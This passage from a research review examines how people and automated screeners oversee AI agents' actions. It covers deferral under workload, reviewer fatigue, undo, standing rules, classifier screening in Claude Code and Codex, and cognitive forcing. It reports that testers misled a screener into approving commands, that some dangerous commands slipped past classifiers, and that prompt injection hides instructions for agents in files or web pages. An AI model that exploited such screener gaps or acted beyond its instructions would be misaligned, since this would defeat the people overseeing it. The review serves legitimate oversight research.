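This rule fails if the person is better at almost everything, because they would then get almost every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) therefore limits how much work each reviewer can take. With a limit, it is best to hand over the cases where the person adds the most. Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of being right about one transaction and an analyst has a 52% chance. For a second transaction, the machine has an 80% chance and the analyst a 95% chance. The machine is less sure about the first, but an analyst with time for only one should get the second, unless a mistake on the first would cost far more.

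Alves and colleagues also allowed for some errors costing more than others, since missing a fraud may be much worse than delaying an honest payment. In tests with simulated teams of nine fraud analysts, their method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

If the workload varies during the day, a fixed threshold for asking a person creates long delays at busy times and wastes reviewers' time at quiet ones. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied a system in which posts wait in a queue for review. They cite figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Their rule sends a post to a person only if the expected harm from trusting the machine outweighs the delay to other posts, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. The same post might go to a moderator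 on a quiet morning but not during a busy evening.

One person may also have to answer questions from several agents at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack a piece of information. An agent can search old records for it, ask the person, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on it. An agent with plenty of other work can be better off asking sooner, because it can keep working while it waits.

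Wang and colleagues also proved that no method that scores each agent separately can always find the best order for the questions, because answering one question delays all the others. Their method compares tasks in pairs. In simulations, its costs were on average 18% to 31% lower than those of three standard rules for when to ask. But the model assumes that the person always answers correctly, however many questions they have already answered.

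### Tracking a reviewer who gets tired

Most work on learning to defer similarly assumes that the expert is equally reliable all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that people improve for a while as they warm up and then get worse with each case. In this model, only the cases people handle themselves tire them, so the system has a reason to save their effort for later cases. On four sets of images, the method scored about one to three points higher than the best alternative on a measure that averages accuracy over different divisions of the work between person and machine.

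The experts in these tests were simulated. Zhang and colleagues also tried making the simulated experts decline along a curve based on real radiologists, whose share of correct recalls when reading mammograms had fallen from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Their method still did best, which shows that it can cope with a realistic rate of decline. But the simulated experts were looking at slides of colon tissue, and the test doesn't show that the method would help real radiologists.

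A system can also track changes in a particular person's accuracy. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that uses the time and an expert's recent answers to estimate whether the expert is currently more likely than the machine to be right, and hands over the case if so. In a test on the recorded answers of three people who had each labelled 200 pictures, it was between 0.8 and 3.8 percentage points more accurate than a system that ignored time, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

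Most of the benefit came from knowing how a person's accuracy usually changes during a session. In simulations of the same three people, giving the system no feedback on their answers made it at most 0.36 points worse. Feedback mattered more when someone had an unexpectedly bad spell. But the system gets feedback only on the cases it hands over, so if it stops handing them over when a person gets tired, it can't detect that the person has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional case to check.

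This is harder to apply to confirmation requests. Mou's system could compare each answer with a known label, but nobody knows the right answer to most of an agent's requests, so a company would need to plant test cases to learn how reliable its reviewers are. An agent can also often wait until the next morning if the person who approves its deletions gets tired. When a person labelling pictures gets tired, it is reasonable to let the machine take over, because the pictures still need labels and a mistake does little harm.

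## Which designs make people check, and at what cost?

Asking at better moments does little good if people still approve whatever appears. Designers have also tried asking less often, changing the request, and changing how people train for the work and divide it. Nearly all of these remedies take time, and several reduce one kind of error but increase another.

### Undo and standing rules

A system doesn't have to ask people to confirm an action it can reverse. With undo, people judge an action by its result, which is usually easier than predicting its effects, and they spend time on it only when something goes wrong. Suppose someone deletes 500 files a year, two of them by mistake, and each confirmation takes two seconds. They spend about 17 minutes a year confirming, and if confirming has become a habit, they may lose both files anyway. With undo, they spend a few seconds restoring the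 two files.

In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic relies on undo for edits inside the project folder. These edits skip even the automated classifier because the user can review them later through version control, but nothing makes the user do so. Undo also fails if nobody notices the damage in time, or if the action affects the outside world. Some email programs let the user cancel a message for a few seconds after pressing "Send", which helps only if they spot a mistake, such as a wrong address, at once.

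People can also write a standing rule that always allows a certain kind of action. If the rule is narrow, such as permission to run a code formatter, one careful decision can replace hundreds of hasty ones. Many rules are much broader. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any command and 43% for rules that allow any program in a language such as Python. The second kind is almost as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send them anywhere. Anthropic's auto mode ignores such rules while it is on.

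### Letting software screen the requests

In 2026 the makers of coding agents began to use a second AI model to answer most requests for approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can edit files in one folder but can't reach the network. When it tries to do something outside the sandbox, the second model allows or rejects the action based on what the user asked for and how much harm the action could do.

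Ten thousand actions from use inside OpenAI illustrate the effect. The sandbox covered 9,280 of them, and the second model approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way forward after four of the rejections, so the user had to answer three questions instead of 720. In a separate test, the model rejected 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions.

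A screener can also check things that a tired person would skip. If Claude Code's agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script does, whereas a user may see only the script's name. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't sway its decision toward approval.

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the benefit. Its classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and 83% of dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones. The classifier would block 83 of these and about 400 harmless actions, so someone who reviewed only the blocked actions would find about one in six dangerous. The other 17 dangerous actions would go ahead. If a person instead answered every request and caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did, 86 would go ahead.

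Critics can object that this only makes people complacent about the screener instead. Someone who answers three questions in 10,000 actions will come to assume that the screener works, and they get no sign when it misses something. The objection seems right, and spot checks wouldn't help much. In the example, only 17 of about 99,500 allowed actions are dangerous, so a person would have to review about 16,100 allowed actions to have a 95% chance of finding a dangerous one.

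A company can test a screener much more thoroughly than it can test its users. The safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's screener with synthetic cases. Anthropic used the results to improve it, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. A screener also doesn't get tired. But every copy has the same weaknesses, so an attacker who gets past one can get past them all. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's screener into approving some commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee.

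Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, agrees that screening is better than constant prompts, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment got past the classifier. He worries most about *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. That would protect the user even if both the classifier and the user made a mistake, but the agent could do less.

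### Making a request harder to ignore

For the requests that remain, a designer can try to slow habituation. Anderson's team made a security warning that kept changing its appearance. Brain scans and mouse tracking both showed much less habituation than with an ordinary warning. Vance and colleagues found a similar benefit outside the laboratory in their three-week phone experiment. Varying the appearance adds almost no time, but it doesn't help people understand the request, and some may mistake an unfamiliar-looking warning for a fake.

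Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, went further by making people engage with the important text. Some of their dialogs blocked the risky choice until the person had, for example, moved the mouse across the name of the software's publisher or typed it. In one experiment, people repeatedly answered a dialog whose highlighted text didn't matter, until that text contained crucial information. Those whose dialogs made them engage with the text were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those with an ordinary dialog.

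The website GitHub similarly asks people to type a project's name before they delete the project. This should stop someone who has selected the wrong project, but not someone who wrongly believes colleagues no longer need a project. The method suits rare, serious actions better than an agent's routine requests, because someone who had to type a phrase 100 times a day would probably start pasting it without reading it.

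### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting people so that they think about a problem before accepting a machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it overlooked the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Under the forcing designs, others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. The table shows how people chose the ingredient when the AI was wrong.

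| | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |

Forcing undid a little less than half of the damage from the wrong advice. But across all the meals, people with forcing did no better than people who saw the suggestion immediately (57% and 56% correct). They must therefore have done slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. If these rates held for other AI systems, forcing would increase correct answers only when the AI was right less than about 80% of the time. It could still be worthwhile with a more accurate AI if following bad advice did more harm than rejecting good advice.

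People in this experiment were almost as willing to use the cognitive forcing designs often (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78, not a significant difference), although researchers often say that people dislike cognitive forcing. They did find the forcing designs more complex. People who trusted the system more and wanted to use it more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its design by customer ratings might therefore pick one that leads people to follow more bad advice.

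More recent results are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some people just clicked "Proceed" before giving their final assessment. Others first had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, consider what would happen if a key step failed, or do both. None of these exercises significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the button. The assumption exercise had the lowest rate of over-reliance, but it was associated with less accurate feedback than the button after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks.

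These exercises may have done so little because they appeared after people had already read and rated the AI's draft, when it was too late to form a view of their own. Timing can't be the full explanation if forcing also fails in other settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy hard thinking, who may need the most help.

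Forcing might help people because it makes them think, or just because it delays them. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) compared these explanations in an experiment with 398 people, who each wrote an essay about the four-day working week. One group had a chatbot that would coach them but wouldn't write text for them until they had stated a position and given a reason for it. For another group, the same chatbot withheld text for as long as it had for someone in the first group, regardless of what they had written themselves. Everyone then looked for errors in eight AI-written passages without AI help.

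People who had to develop an argument finished checking the passages faster than those who only had to wait, with similar accuracy. They didn't catch more errors, and across all the groups, people recognised only about half of the flawed passages. Two problems weaken this comparison. The researchers recruited the delay group later instead of assigning people at random, and 34 of its 94 members finished without receiving the writing feature, some because of a software fault.

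*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues against adding the same friction everywhere. It draws on a 2023 study of 20 programmers, which distinguished between those who know what they want and use AI to get it faster, and those who are still exploring their options. The first group may need an interruption to make them think, which the second is already doing. The paper also suggests that protecting a check from time pressure may matter as much as adding one. This makes sense, because someone with a deadline in ten minutes may rush through a question designed to make them think.

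### Explanations that make checking easier

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), tested whether explaining an AI's recommendations helps people judge them. Participants decided whether reviews were positive or negative and answered law-school admission questions, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the combined result didn't improve.

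*Who Does What?* cites a study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a research review, says that attempts to improve how people rely on AI have had mixed results, and that studies have often reported that explanations cause over-reliance.

In five studies by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), 731 people solved mazes with an AI that suggested the way out. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made it easier to check the AI's answer than to solve the maze. Tracing a marked route through a complicated maze is much quicker than finding one, but checking a long written description of the route might take as much effort as starting again. In one of the studies, people also over-relied on the AI less when they could earn more for being right.

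When an agent asks to delete old branches, a paragraph explaining why they are no longer needed might only persuade the user. A list of the branches, with the date and author of each one's last change, would let the user check in a few seconds. The interface study by Hossain and colleagues is consistent with this, since people approved fewer unsafe actions when they could see the evidence.

Even a display designed for checking can mislead people. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people use an agent that operates a web browser. The agent described each step, but people found the record long and repetitive and missed small errors. In one case, the agent was supposed to add a pizza to a person's shopping basket but also added garlic puffs and fries, and the person didn't correct it. In another task, people working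 with the agent had to find how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and they got the wrong answer in ten of 12 attempts.

The researchers then tested three ways of summarising the agent's work with another 12 people. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a summary of the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had been reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, so a clear account of the plan may reassure people even when the answer is wrong.

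For the final study, the researchers built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. A further 12 people found errors faster with it (*g* = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (*g* = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85). With so few people, these estimates are very rough. If the pattern is real, a company that measured only speed and satisfaction would think the display had made its users better at checking.

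### Practising with failures

People who use a reliable system rarely see it fail, so trainers can stage failures for them. In 2008 J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated life-support system with a computer that diagnosed faults. They told everyone that the computer could be wrong, but only half saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. That half later checked more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis. The experiment was too small to show reliably how much the staged failures reduced the number of wrong diagnoses people followed.

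Even a warning may help when the advice comes from an AI. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and warnings about its errors made them less likely to adopt its bias.

The effects of training before the job can wear off, so some organisations also plant failures in the work itself. Airport X-ray machines can insert an image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag, then show the screener whether they caught it. Real weapons are too rare to give screeners this practice and feedback.

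In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching simulated luggage missed 7% of target objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. In 2007, Wolfe's team gave people short bursts of practice with common targets and told them whether their answers were right. Afterwards, people continued to miss fewer rare targets. Rarity had mainly made people less willing to report a target, rather than worse at telling images apart, so practice that makes them more willing should also produce more false alarms.

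Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output, and giving a break, a different task or more training to anyone who misses them. Suppose one real request in 1,000 is bad, and a company adds one planted bad request for every 50 real ones. A reviewer would then see 21 bad requests in 1,020, or about 2%, instead of 0.1%. Reviews would take only 2% more time, but nearly all the errors the reviewer caught would be planted, and the reviewer might learn to recognise those.

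The company must also make sure that a planted action is never carried out, even if someone approves it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance, and that people may start aiming for a good score instead of overseeing carefully. Someone who expects to lose their job over a missed test could protect themselves by rejecting far too many actions.

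### Second reviewers, breaks and workload

A second reviewer can catch more errors if the two people judge independently. If each catches 60% of bad actions, together they catch 84%. But if either of them can stop an action and each rejects 6% of good ones, together they reject almost 12%. The gain shrinks if they miss the same errors, or if each checks less carefully because the other is there. In Skitka's study, pairs of students made about as many errors as people flying alone, which suggests that this is a danger in practice. Having the second person decide before seeing the first person's answer should help, though it means doing every review twice.

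Mitchell and colleagues also want actions to be approved by someone other than the person who benefits from them. A programmer who approves an agent's commands usually wants the task finished, and so has a reason to overlook a doubtful step. A colleague has less reason to overlook it, but also knows less about what the programmer wanted.

Breaks and rotation deal with fatigue more directly. European aviation rules normally limit X-ray screeners to 20 minutes of continuous viewing. A company could similarly limit how many requests a person answers in a session. But a break can at best return people to how well they did when fresh, and Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Changing reviewers halfway through an agent's task can also make checking worse, because the new reviewer doesn't know what the agent has already done. Mitchell and colleagues recommend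 breaks, rotation and shared shifts for overseeing agents, but don't test them.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Error it reduces | Error or cost it increases | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Lasting harm from mistakes that people notice | Harm that people notice too late or can't reverse | Good reasons, but little direct testing |
| Narrow standing rules | Approvals given out of habit | Bad actions that a rule allows | Weak, and people often write rules that are too broad |
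| Automated screening | Missed dangerous actions and needless interruptions | Weaknesses shared by every copy, and less attentive users | Strong gains in company tests, but little independent confirmation |
| Varied appearance | Requests that people stop noticing | Possible confusion with fake warnings | Fairly good, from laboratory and field experiments |
| Engaging with key text | Approvals without reading | Time spent on every request | Good in short experiments, unclear over months |
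| Cognitive forcing | Following wrong advice | Effort, and some rejection of good advice | Mixed, with weaker results in recent studies |
| Explanations | Following wrong advice, if checking becomes easier | False confidence, if the explanation only persuades | Fairly good that the effect depends on the effort of checking |
| Practice with failures | Checking too little | Training time | Promising but based on small experiments |
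| Planted test items | Missing rare dangers | False alarms, extra work and surveillance of staff | Good for visual searches, little for approving agents' actions |
| Second reviewers | Errors that one person misses | Twice the work and more needless rejections | Weak unless the reviewers judge independently |
| Breaks and workload limits | Errors caused by fatigue | More staff and lost knowledge of the task | Good for watching tasks, little for approving agents' actions |
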